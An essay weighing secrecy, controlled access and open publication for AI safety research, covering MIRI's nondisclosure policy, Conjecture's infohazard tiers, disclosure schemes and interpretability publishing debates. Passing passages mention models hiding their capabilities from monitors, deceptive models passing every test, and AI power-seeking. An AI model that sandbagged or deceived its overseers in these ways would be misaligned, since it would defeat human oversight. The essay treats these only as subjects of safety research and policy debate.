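One commenter disliked the post's mocking tone and its treatment of alignment researchers as a single group, but agreed that most of the drawbacks it described were real. The commenter still defended withholding some ideas after weighing each one. If an idea is so important that anyone building AGI must eventually discover it, a researcher can keep it quiet, continue to think about it and publish the safety work that depends on it once somebody else has announced it. Rediscovery, usually an argument against secrecy, becomes a reason for it here. The safety benefit arrives later, but the researcher has not sped up capabilities research.

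### What secrecy costs

MIRI expected its policy to be expensive. Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them through collaboration.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- MIRI would receive fewer useful ideas and criticisms from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
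- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

He was not very worried about the second drawback and planned to offset part of the first. He expected most of the rest to be felt in full, but thought research would still go faster overall.

A later MIRI project, which ran from September 2022 to September 2023, provides some evidence about outside criticism. Thomas Kwa, one of its researchers, describes it in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), an online dialogue with several teammates. Soares advised the team but withheld most of his specific ideas because they were close to capabilities insights. Team members needed his approval to share anything he did tell them. Because they were there to learn his way of thinking, they could share their own ideas only after long discussions about which parts came from him. Kwa says this strongly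 discouraged them from sharing anything.

Late in the project, the team spoke to an outside researcher, Buck Shlegeris. Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard Shlegeris's criticisms sooner. Kwa thinks the team was too cautious and suggests that such groups work publicly until they produce impressive results, then go private. Working publicly would give them early criticism, but on Soares's view, the consequences of early insights may be the hardest to foresee.

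The project also shows how secrecy can undo one of its own benefits. In 2018 Soares wanted researchers to share ideas freely inside MIRI and to worry about safety only before wider release. Four years later, he was withholding ideas from a team inside MIRI, restricting the internal sharing that the policy was meant to allow. But secrecy was probably not the main reason for the team's poor results. Kwa also blames inexperience, vague problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. His teammate Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time. He agreed, though, that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

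The effect on funding is easier to see but hard to measure. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that the campaign raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the evidence to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI also listed lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and the absence of very large gifts as factors, but could not say how much each one mattered.

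Large funders continued to support MIRI. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, more than seven times what the 2019 campaign had raised. A funder that can question researchers in private may need fewer published papers than a small donor does. A new organisation without an established reputation or a patient funder would find the same policy harder to sustain.

### The failed programme and the turn to policy

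When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about its consequences. The first important result came in December 2020, when Soares said that the non-public research he had been most excited about, the search for new foundations for AI, had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

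Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He did not mention secrecy, but it could have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw sooner or new collaborators might have improved the execution. Nobody ran the same programme in the open for comparison. MIRI published some theoretical work during those years, but on different problems. Its leaders were pessimistic about most of other groups' alignment proposals, so in their view open discussion had not solved the problem either.

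Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research considerably, but in 2020 he said that MIRI had given up on the programme partly because the work was moving too slowly. The programme might have been even slower if MIRI had published everything. Still, after about three years, any gain in speed from secrecy had not been enough to produce results that satisfied MIRI.

The failure is even weaker evidence about whether secrecy prevented acceleration. A theory that does not work may still contain partial ideas that would have helped capabilities researchers, or it may contain nothing useful to them, in which case MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy and gained no protection. Only people who have seen the work can judge which is true, and outsiders cannot learn from its mistakes unless MIRI releases it.

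MIRI then changed its strategy. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that since 2023 it has sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings than it expected. The *April 2024 Newsletter* calls broad public communication and policy change MIRI's new top priority. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

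The new strategy brought in more money from the public. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, its first fundraiser since 2019 raised about $3.4 million, the most in its history, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Donors could now see more of what they were funding, but public concern about AI had also grown greatly since 2019.

In 2018 MIRI left most public outreach to others so that its researchers could concentrate on alignment. It now says that candour about the risks of AI is generally a good default. MIRI did not present this change as a rejection of secrecy. Candour about risks is compatible with secrecy about research, because a warning must reach the public to have any effect but a technical result can stay private.

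## The case for controlled access

In 2018 Nate Soares kept MIRI's results inside one organisation. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he suggests a wider group for risky findings in interpretability, a field he had long supported in public. He argues that interpretability researchers should stop publishing once their understanding could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. They could instead join a network spanning several organisations, whose members would share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to push that frontier.

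A network like this is useful only if it keeps a larger share of publication's benefits than of its risks. The promise is meant to reduce the risks without excluding people who could use a finding for safety.

Soares admits that sharing less widely slows research. He also accepts that open publication could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of a good outcome, though he suspects it doesn't. In 2023 he guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing the field would hinder growth it needed. He therefore favours open work at first and private work later. He expects the field to stumble on serious capabilities improvements before it understands AI well enough to save anyone, so researchers would have to go private before then. He thought it much more important for capabilities researchers to stop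 publishing, and he left interpretability researchers to weigh the drawbacks for themselves.

The timing is difficult because researchers have to recognise the dangerous stage before they reach it. One reader suggested preparing early, with confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, and standard security levels for messages between them.

Another reader thought that Soares underestimated the drawbacks of secrecy because he treated interpretability as a search for insights, when much of it is building tools. Tools improve as thousands of people use them, report faults and add small features. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone who trained a model could then easily look inside it. A closed network might preserve most of the benefit of a theory that 50 specialists can develop, but would preserve much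 less of the benefit of a tool that needs thousands of users.

### Conjecture's three tiers

Soares did not say who would admit members to the network or what would happen to someone who broke the promise. Conjecture had already written rules on both points for its own staff and collaborators. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could directly speed up progress towards AGI, such as code or a technique that trains networks faster. Conjecture also conceals its interest in such techniques when they are already published, because that interest could draw attention to them.

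The policy has three tiers:

- Secret information goes only to named individuals, who may work outside the company.
- Private information goes to a group with looser boundaries, such as the whole company or part of the alignment community.
- Public information is open to everyone.

When a project starts, its leader chooses the tier together with an "infohazard coordinator", who is Conjecture's chief executive. They consider what information the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

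Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. Staff share the information by word of mouth where possible. People on a secret project may tell colleagues that they are working on something secret, but nothing more. These internal barriers also help keep a finding from capabilities staff in the same company. To add someone to a secret project's list, a member asks the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles objections and can veto even a unanimous choice.

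At Conjecture, a secret project becomes private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. The company publishes private information only if all the members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. It avoids trying to make public information private again. It can reclassify information as secret if the information proves especially sensitive, but whoever proposes this must justify it, and everyone who already knows the information must be listed.

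Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about the decision with everyone who shares the secret. If the coordinator is suspected, the next executive in line decides, possibly with outside reviewers. Conjecture treats honest mistakes leniently so that people report them quickly.

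Unanimity gives every member a veto, which biases the decision towards secrecy. If each of six members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding to be dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks its release is 47%. With 12 members the chance is 72%, so a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Conjecture could reduce this bias by asking for a large majority of members, as it already does with outsiders.

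### Using a system without possessing it

Conjecture's tiers control who learns a finding, while structured access controls what outsiders can do with a model by letting them use it without receiving its weights. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Because approved users reached the model over the internet, OpenAI could forbid uses such as spam, watch for violations and close accounts. It also had to stop users from copying or modifying the model, because someone with the weights could retrain it and remove its safeguards.

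Shevlane explains why controlled access is hard to apply to know-how. A developer can let others use a trained model as a tool while keeping the underlying information private, but a training method is a set of instructions. People can't use it until they know enough to use it for purposes other than safety too. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users couldn't generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Anyone who has learned a method can also pass it on.

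Structured access does carry over to findings that a laboratory can turn into a service. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send a developer an interpretability program, which the developer would run on its private model before returning the results. Similarly, a laboratory with a secret method for detecting deception could offer to test other companies' models. The company must still give the laboratory its weights, or the laboratory must give the company its tool, unless both trust a third party to hold the weights and the tool.

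*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems that do research. Scientists working on sensitive topics would use these systems only through monitored connections, after identity checks, and would lose access if they showed dangerous intent. These controls protect the system better than they protect its findings, because a scientist who learns a new training method from the system will still have it after losing access.

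### Releasing the evidence without the method

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a scheme for findings themselves. It has four levels of disclosure:

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the tests, overall results and a summary of known uncertainties |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without the prompts, weights or attack details that could add capabilities, plus a logged reason for the redactions |
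| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, which goes only to vetted people who try to repeat or break the result |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

The scheme separates the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which keep secret how they make a drug but publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical plans. The comparison works well for claims about a particular system, such as that one model refuses to help with weapons, because outsiders can test that model. It works less well for a claim that a method makes models safe in general, because critics may need to know the method to work out where it would fail.

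Navaie worries that "infohazard" could become an excuse for hiding inconvenient results, and so proposes that a committee approve each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They would record who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level of restriction applies and when to reconsider it. A public log would name the members and describe the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could appeal to a new committee. The requirements would increase with the stakes, so an early conjecture would need little more than a clear label, while a claim used to justify deployment would need independent testing and a standing review body.

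Navaie would announce every restriction in a log, while Conjecture wants even the number of secret projects kept from people who don't need to know it. Announcing a restriction makes abuse easier to detect but also shows rivals where to look. The committee's form also suits weapons better than acceleration, because a rival company that uses a finding to build a better product is doing ordinary business, not misusing the finding. Navaie calls the scheme a proposal that still needs trials.

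### One finding in three parts

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that lets a simple monitor detect when models are hiding their capabilities, and that also makes training cheaper. The laboratory could handle the finding as follows.

The laboratory publishes its claim, including how many planted cases the monitor caught, how many false alarms it raised, how the test worked and where the monitor failed. It gives a written description of the method to two university groups and a government institute, none of which trains frontier models. These three organisations write their own code, try the method on a small open model with new test cases, and publish their conclusions without asking the laboratory's permission. Only the laboratory staff who need the training code, which accounts for most of the saving, have access to it.

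Because the replicators write their own code, they won't repeat the laboratory's programming errors. But if they can't reproduce the result, they cannot tell whether the method is wrong or the description left out something important. The laboratory could then run its code on test cases the replicators choose and send back the results.

The earlier expected-value model can show how far to restrict access. In its worked example, full publication has a safety benefit of 0.2 units, and acceleration would do one unit of harm. The shares below are made up.

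| Step | Share of benefit | Share of expected harm | Worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the claim | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Share the method with replicators | 40% | 25% | 32% |
| Publish the method and code | 40% | 70% | 11% |

Publishing the claim and sharing the method together produce 60% of the benefit and 30% of the harm, the same shares as controlled access in the earlier example. At a 20% chance of acceleration, the laboratory should do both and keep the code secret. At 50%, sharing the method would do more harm than good, but publishing the claim alone would still be worth 0.015 units. A laboratory that made a single decision for the whole finding would have kept all of it secret.

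The estimate of harm from the claim is the least certain of these numbers, because proof that something can be done is sometimes the main hazard. If the claim accounted for half of the expected harm, publishing it would be worthwhile only if the chance of acceleration were below 8%. The laboratory can lower that share by not mentioning the cheaper training in its public claim, but a log entry that lists "training code" among the withheld material might reveal it.

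### Who counts as trusted

The replicators in this example were easy to trust because they did not build frontier models. Many of the people who could do the most with a safety finding work for companies that do. A safety researcher at one of these companies may sincerely promise not to advance the frontier, but she shares an employer with the people training the next model. She may also change jobs. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to an analysis by the firm Zeki Data reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). *My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes further and claims that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it.

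Leaving out the frontier companies reduces the risk, but it also prevents the developers of the most dangerous models from using the finding to make them safer. Suppose a network that includes their safety teams keeps 80% of the benefit and 50% of the expected harm, while a network without them keeps 30% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. With the same stakes as before, the larger network is best if the chance of acceleration is below 25%, the smaller one is best between 25% and 60%, and secrecy is best above 60%. A single list of trusted people would therefore be too narrow for some findings and too broad for others.

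Controlled access also requires someone to decide who gets it. OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. If such a body also controlled access to sensitive findings, the leading companies would decide which of their rivals could see those findings.

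A group that shares research only among its members would give them an advantage over everyone outside it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption from antitrust law "sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Other current and former officials think companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. US guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but doesn't settle how they may coordinate on capabilities or the pace of development. A finding that improves monitoring and also makes training cheaper would concern both security and capabilities.

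Soares's promise not to use shared findings to build better models could raise a legal problem if companies made it to one another. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint commitment to slow capabilities as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and the promise looks similar to such a commitment.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that restricting access concentrates power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead of developers. He adds that open release distributes power less widely than people assume, because it lets everyone use a technology without giving anyone a say in how others use it. His answer depends on institutions that companies do not control, but companies would control the planned standards body.

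### Checking claims from outside

Controlled access can bring more scrutiny than publication, because three replicators with a duty to report may test a method harder than thousands of readers who have no particular reason to. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. Navaie was the only person to score the papers, and the sample is tiny, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check is only 28%.

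Replication under controlled access works only if the replicators see enough to check the claim and can publish what they find. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, compares short tests without access to a model's inner workings to a scientific paper without its code, because in both cases outsiders cannot establish whether the claim is true. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice.

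In September 2026 Amodei proposed a stronger arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed they should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work.

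Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications if it has worked with them before, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it asks only for the removal of confidential information, not for approval of full reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. Readers who know that something is missing can trust the conclusion less, but they can't tell whether the missing passage would have reversed it. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

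### Safety and commercial advantage

Companies have commercial reasons to restrict research even if they think it poses no danger. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Later coverage mostly repeats their account rather than confirming it independently. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

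The embargo might still have slowed AI slightly, because keeping a better training technique from rivals for six months has the same effect on them whether the company fears a catastrophe or a loss of customers. A company can also sincerely cite safety while its shareholders benefit commercially, so we can infer little about its motives from how it handles new techniques.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Findings like these can help people judge whether a system is safe, and usually do little to help anyone build a stronger one. A developer might reasonably delay them while someone repairs a flaw that attackers could exploit, but fear of acceleration would rarely justify keeping them secret. Conjecture's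 secrecy policy explicitly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

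## The case for open publication

Controlled access requires someone to choose who receives a finding, and the leading AI companies may end up choosing for everyone else. Open publication avoids this problem because nobody needs permission to read. Its supporters also think it carries little risk, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to build stronger systems, while a much larger field is working on exactly that. Safety researchers should therefore account for only a small share of capabilities progress by accident, even though they produce much of the progress in safety.

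### The argument from proportion

Christiano, who also proposed the ratio model, quantified this argument in a forum discussion. He wrote that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

He compared safety researchers with people trying to speed up AI. He guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because the newcomers would crowd into the same problems and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less, since they aim at something else. The speedup from their work would stay below 1% as long as it advances capabilities less than a third as much as direct capabilities work. In his ratio model, Christiano guessed that it advances them a tenth as much, which would give a speedup of 0.3%.

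If dangerous AI were otherwise five years away, a 1% speedup would bring it about 18 days closer, and a 0.3% speedup would bring it between five and six days closer. Christiano called his figure a rough a priori argument and told readers to look at the facts of each case.

Another forum commenter applied the same reasoning to secrecy, estimating that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was just as good at it, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10%. The commenter compared this with a case in which safety researchers stop publishing and their work slows by half. The 50% is an assumption, but secrecy could slow safety research by much less than that and still do more harm than good.

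This reasoning depends on which researchers are counted. Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* points out that few machine-learning researchers work at the cutting edge, and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. A safety team at a frontier company could therefore have been a large share of those researchers. This objection is weaker in 2026, because several rich companies are competing to build the same kind of system.

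A more lasting weakness is that the estimate treats a finding as a fixed amount of labour, although everyone can use the same idea at once. If there are 300 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, a finding that saves each field three person-years of work adds 1% to a year of safety research and only 0.03% to a year of capabilities research. But a finding that makes every researcher 1% faster speeds up both fields equally, whatever their size.

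Christiano doubts that clever ideas from safety researchers often work like this. He wrote that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that most matter less than spending more money on larger models. For the same reason, he thinks RLHF had only a modest effect. His estimate is therefore more convincing for ordinary papers than for a rare method that the whole field could adopt within months.

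### What publication buys

Publishing a safety method makes it available to every developer, including companies that no trusted network would admit. This matters because one careless company could cause a catastrophe even if all its rivals knew how to prevent it. Developers adopt safety methods unevenly, but they need to know about a method before they can adopt it.

Publication also exposes mistakes. Researchers check their work more carefully and explain it better when they expect strangers to read it, and outsiders can repeat the experiments or find flaws in the arguments. Kwa's team at MIRI heard its most useful criticism late because it worked in private. But publication only makes outside checks possible. Navaie's small pilot study found no such checks, so a laboratory that publishes to get criticism may have to ask for it.

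Newcomers depend on open papers because they cannot see documents that circulate privately. Publishing is also how unknown researchers usually get noticed by employers or funders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with each other, as well as from non-profits and universities such as MIT and Harvard. Such a paper would be hard to produce if researchers kept their results inside their own organisations.

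A mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that recruiting academics to safety research may even slow capabilities research. His colleagues will publish something anyway, so each paper on interpretability may replace one aimed directly at stronger AI. He expected them to drift towards work useful for both safety and capabilities, but still thought this better than what they were doing.

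Another researcher replied that attention can also speed up capabilities research. Admired interpretability papers had already inspired people to design better network architectures, the researcher said, and capabilities researchers give the most prestige to work that helps them. This researcher preferred invitation-only workshops, which can attract suitable people without advertising to everyone else. Such workshops probably carry less risk, but they miss people the organisers have never heard of.

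Governments need public evidence as well. A regulator that wants to require a safety test has to show that the test works, and companies that oppose the rule will ask for proof. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, notes that workshop papers do little to explain AI risks to the public, because public communication favours peer-reviewed work. Interpretability research might also help policymakers if it showed that alignment is very hard. Such a result could settle a long dispute and strengthen the case for limits, though it would not by itself make any system safer.

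### Interpretability as a widely used tool

A writer known as 1a3orn objected to Soares's closed network, arguing that tools need many users. He thought one big theoretical insight, which a small closed group might find, would not be enough.

1a3orn's examples include cars, which changed many times after the first models, and PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. Contributions to such libraries range from a corrected line of documentation to a complete rewrite. He imagines a similar package for interpretability that every PyTorch user would run on their own models.

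Many small improvements can have a large combined effect because they build on one another. Ten changes that each make a tool 10% faster would together make it about 2.6 times as fast, and fifty would make it about 117 times as fast. Real improvements rarely multiply so neatly, but a closed group that makes only a fifth of the changes could still lose far more than four-fifths of the benefit.

1a3orn grants that better tools would probably advance capabilities too. He would still accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years in return for tools that everyone uses.

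Gaining six months over five years means progress is 10% faster, more than ten times the speedup Christiano estimates for all of safety research. 1a3orn's argument therefore holds even if the side effects are large, provided the tools reduce risk by more than six extra months would. In the expected-value model, if acceleration is certain and each month of it does one unit of harm, the safety benefit would have to exceed six units.

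Whether the tools are that valuable depends on how developers use them. 1a3orn expects people to look inside their models to improve them, which is also how the tools would advance capabilities. A developer who sees signs of deception and releases the model anyway has gained speed but not safety. A critic of open interpretability research added that someone could build a general AI system out of well-understood parts and still not understand the whole. 1a3orn acknowledged that his picture might be wrong, and that progress surely needs some mixture of insights and tools.

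### Deciding case by case

In April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, examined whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research. They concluded that there is no general answer. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and first showing it to a few trusted people if that potential is high.

Hobbhahn and Chan rated the risk by type of finding. They thought that finding one more circuit, a part of a network that performs an identifiable step, posed very little risk because it mostly confirms what people already know. They also considered probes, simple programs that detect whether a model is representing a particular concept, fairly safe. They worried more about basic insights into how networks work, because these can change how developers design or train them.

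One such insight might concern superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough here could make language models much easier to understand but also cut the computing power they need by a factor of ten. A technique for separating the overlapping concepts in a finished model would probably help capabilities less than a theory of how the network packs them together.

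They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They knew of only two capabilities papers that drew on the interpretation of existing networks, one of them on an architecture called H3. But they warned that this was not very reassuring, because a few findings account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm still knows little about what a major one would do.

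They also considered options between secrecy and full publication. A researcher can send a private document to colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, upload a paper to a public archive or present it at a large conference. They argued that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a small group of specialists, while a wider audience mainly brings recruits and academic credit. So the first few dozen readers of a risky finding may provide most of its safety benefit. A forum post can still spread beyond its intended audience, as Nanda found when a social media thread about his work went viral.

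Hobbhahn and Chan also printed the opinions of several other researchers. One, who gave his name only as Richard, would publish almost everything in the field and ranked accidental acceleration low among the things to worry about. Nanda wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and thought it hopeless to trace more distant effects. Stephen Casper, of MIT, pointed out that many methods that make models more interpretable also make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those methods.

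### How much publishing norms could matter

Commenters on the post argued about numbers. One repeated the argument from proportion and saw no evidence that interpretability was unusually useful for capabilities. This commenter wrote that researchers who are not trying to get more out of the training process are unlikely to do so by accident, because getting more out of it is hard and many people are already trying.

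An opponent replied that anyone who wanted to build general AI quickly would do well to hire Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher whose articles often appear in university courses on machine learning. The first commenter answered that courses use the articles because they are interesting and well presented, not because they make anyone a better engineer. The two discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most recommended readings in a survey of good engineers. The first commenter offered even odds that none would. The opponent asked for two-to-one odds because the list would have only ten places.

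The opponent conceded that almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of progress in capabilities, but thought that publishing norms across the field could change the speed of that progress by about 10%. Depending on how dangerous AI is, this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. The sceptic then accepted that norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought that they would also substantially affect interpretability and that the proposed restrictions would do more harm than good.

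Neither side showed how it would calculate the 10%, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Christiano's estimate. If all the side effects of safety research add less than 1% to the speed of progress, stricter rules for safety papers can't have a larger effect than that. A 10% effect is possible only if Christiano's estimate is far too low or capabilities researchers also publish less. Soares thought restraint by capabilities researchers mattered much more, but a safety organisation can't bring that about by withholding its own papers.

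### One path of discovery

Critics of open publication argue that interpretability research has done little for either capabilities or safety because it does not work well yet.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post aimed to understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough that a programmer could write out its method by hand and discard the network. Anyone who understood networks this well could probably build much better ones. The commenter expected the ability to align networks to grow roughly in proportion to the ability to strengthen them, much as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. Some insights might help with one a little more than the other, but researchers would probably recognise them only years after publication.

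Hobbhahn and Chan largely agreed that the two kinds of usefulness rise together. Some developers describe the link as an advantage. In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that capabilities and alignment research are "almost the same thing" and that progress in each had helped the other, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Goodfire predicts in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that better tools will make AI "more useful, more reliable, and more aligned". Both companies gain commercially if this is true, so their statements are weak evidence that safety will benefit as much as usefulness.

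Even if the objection is right, it does not by itself favour secrecy. In the expected-value model, increasing the benefit and the expected harm by the same factor does not change which choice is better. Christiano made a related point about choosing projects. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone. He is right unless a unit of capabilities progress does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

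Safety research may also gain more than capabilities research from an understanding of how networks work. Most past advances in capabilities came from broad ideas and trial and error, without detailed knowledge of what happens inside a network. Developers can continue this way because they can test whether a model has become more capable. Trial and error works less well against deception, since a deceptive model may pass every test its developers set. If so, a good theory of networks would speed up advances in capabilities that researchers could make anyway, but it would allow advances in safety that they might not make otherwise.

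Some useful safety work also does little to advance AI capabilities. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods. A developer can afford to run a probe on every request, while using a second language model as a monitor might cost 100 times as much. Knowing how to build these probes does not make the next model more intelligent, though it may make the model easier to sell. Training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures can even reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones.

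The objection bears mainly on when to publish. If interpretability becomes dangerous as it becomes useful, its harmless record so far is weak evidence that it will stay harmless, and a policy of publishing everything would fail when the findings matter most. Soares's plan to work openly now and privately later follows from this view.

If the objection is right, secrecy also does more harm, because the withheld findings include the best safety work. The sceptic about publishing norms was unsure whether a tool that could explain an entire network should be published. The sceptic thought that the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up more of it, and that such a tool would leave little of that research to do. But developers would still need the tool to check their models, so wide adoption would then bring the most benefit.

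### A journal for alignment research

In 2026 a group of researchers founded the Alignment Journal to publish this kind of work openly. By September its editors were inviting selected papers, and they planned to accept submissions from everyone in October. Christiano is one of its advisers.

The Alignment Journal invites theorems, formal frameworks and precise arguments that would still matter if today's models disappeared, especially ideas that might apply to future superintelligent systems. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep similar theory secret. One of the journal's senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy, is a former MIRI research associate.

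Publication alone does not guarantee scrutiny, so the editors also try to supply it. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with more for thorough and prompt reports. A reviewer will write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The editors invite refutations and reports of failed attempts, which could spare other researchers from repeating the same failures. They also consider how easily others can reproduce a result.

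The journal's rules do little to prevent acceleration. Better performance on ordinary tasks is not enough to get a paper accepted, which removes one reward for capabilities work. But a theory that improves no scores when it is published could still help capabilities researchers. The founders planned an ethics review for immediate and demonstrable harms, and were wary of judging a paper's long-term effects. The journal also requires authors, with few exceptions, to post their papers in a public archive before submitting them, so a finding that could speed up AI is usually public before a reviewer sees it.

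The new journal shows that some prominent alignment researchers favour openness even for basic theory. Readers can't tell from it how much other work stays private, because researchers seldom announce what they withhold.

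## The case for choosing different research

The Alignment Journal's editors can only accept or reject completed research, but researchers decide earlier, when they choose what to work on. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and several colleagues advise researchers to pick projects that make AI safer without making it more capable, and then to publish the results. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks that even such projects can do harm, because solving a problem that company leaders already worry about may lead them to release a dangerous system sooner.

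### Safety gains without capability gains

Hendrycks and his colleagues use the term "capabilities externalities" for the unwanted side effects of safety research on AI progress. To check for them, a team measures a model's safety and general capabilities before and after applying its method.

Suppose a model resists 60% of attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers and gets 70% of a set of exam questions right. If a new training method raises its resistance to 80% and leaves its exam score at 70%, the team can publish the method with little worry. If the exam score also rises to 78%, part of the safety gain may come from the model being more capable, and rivals will want the method whether or not they care about safety.

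One project on the group's list is to make AI systems averse to gaining power. The group expects this to reduce general capabilities slightly, because a system that avoids power has fewer ways to reach its goals. It also expects power-seeking to get worse as models improve, because it will work better for them. Ordinary progress in AI therefore won't solve the problem, and a solution would do little to speed up that progress. But competing companies may not want a method that makes their products less effective.

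In the expected-value model, choosing projects this way keeps both the chance and the likely size of any acceleration low, which makes open publication the best option.

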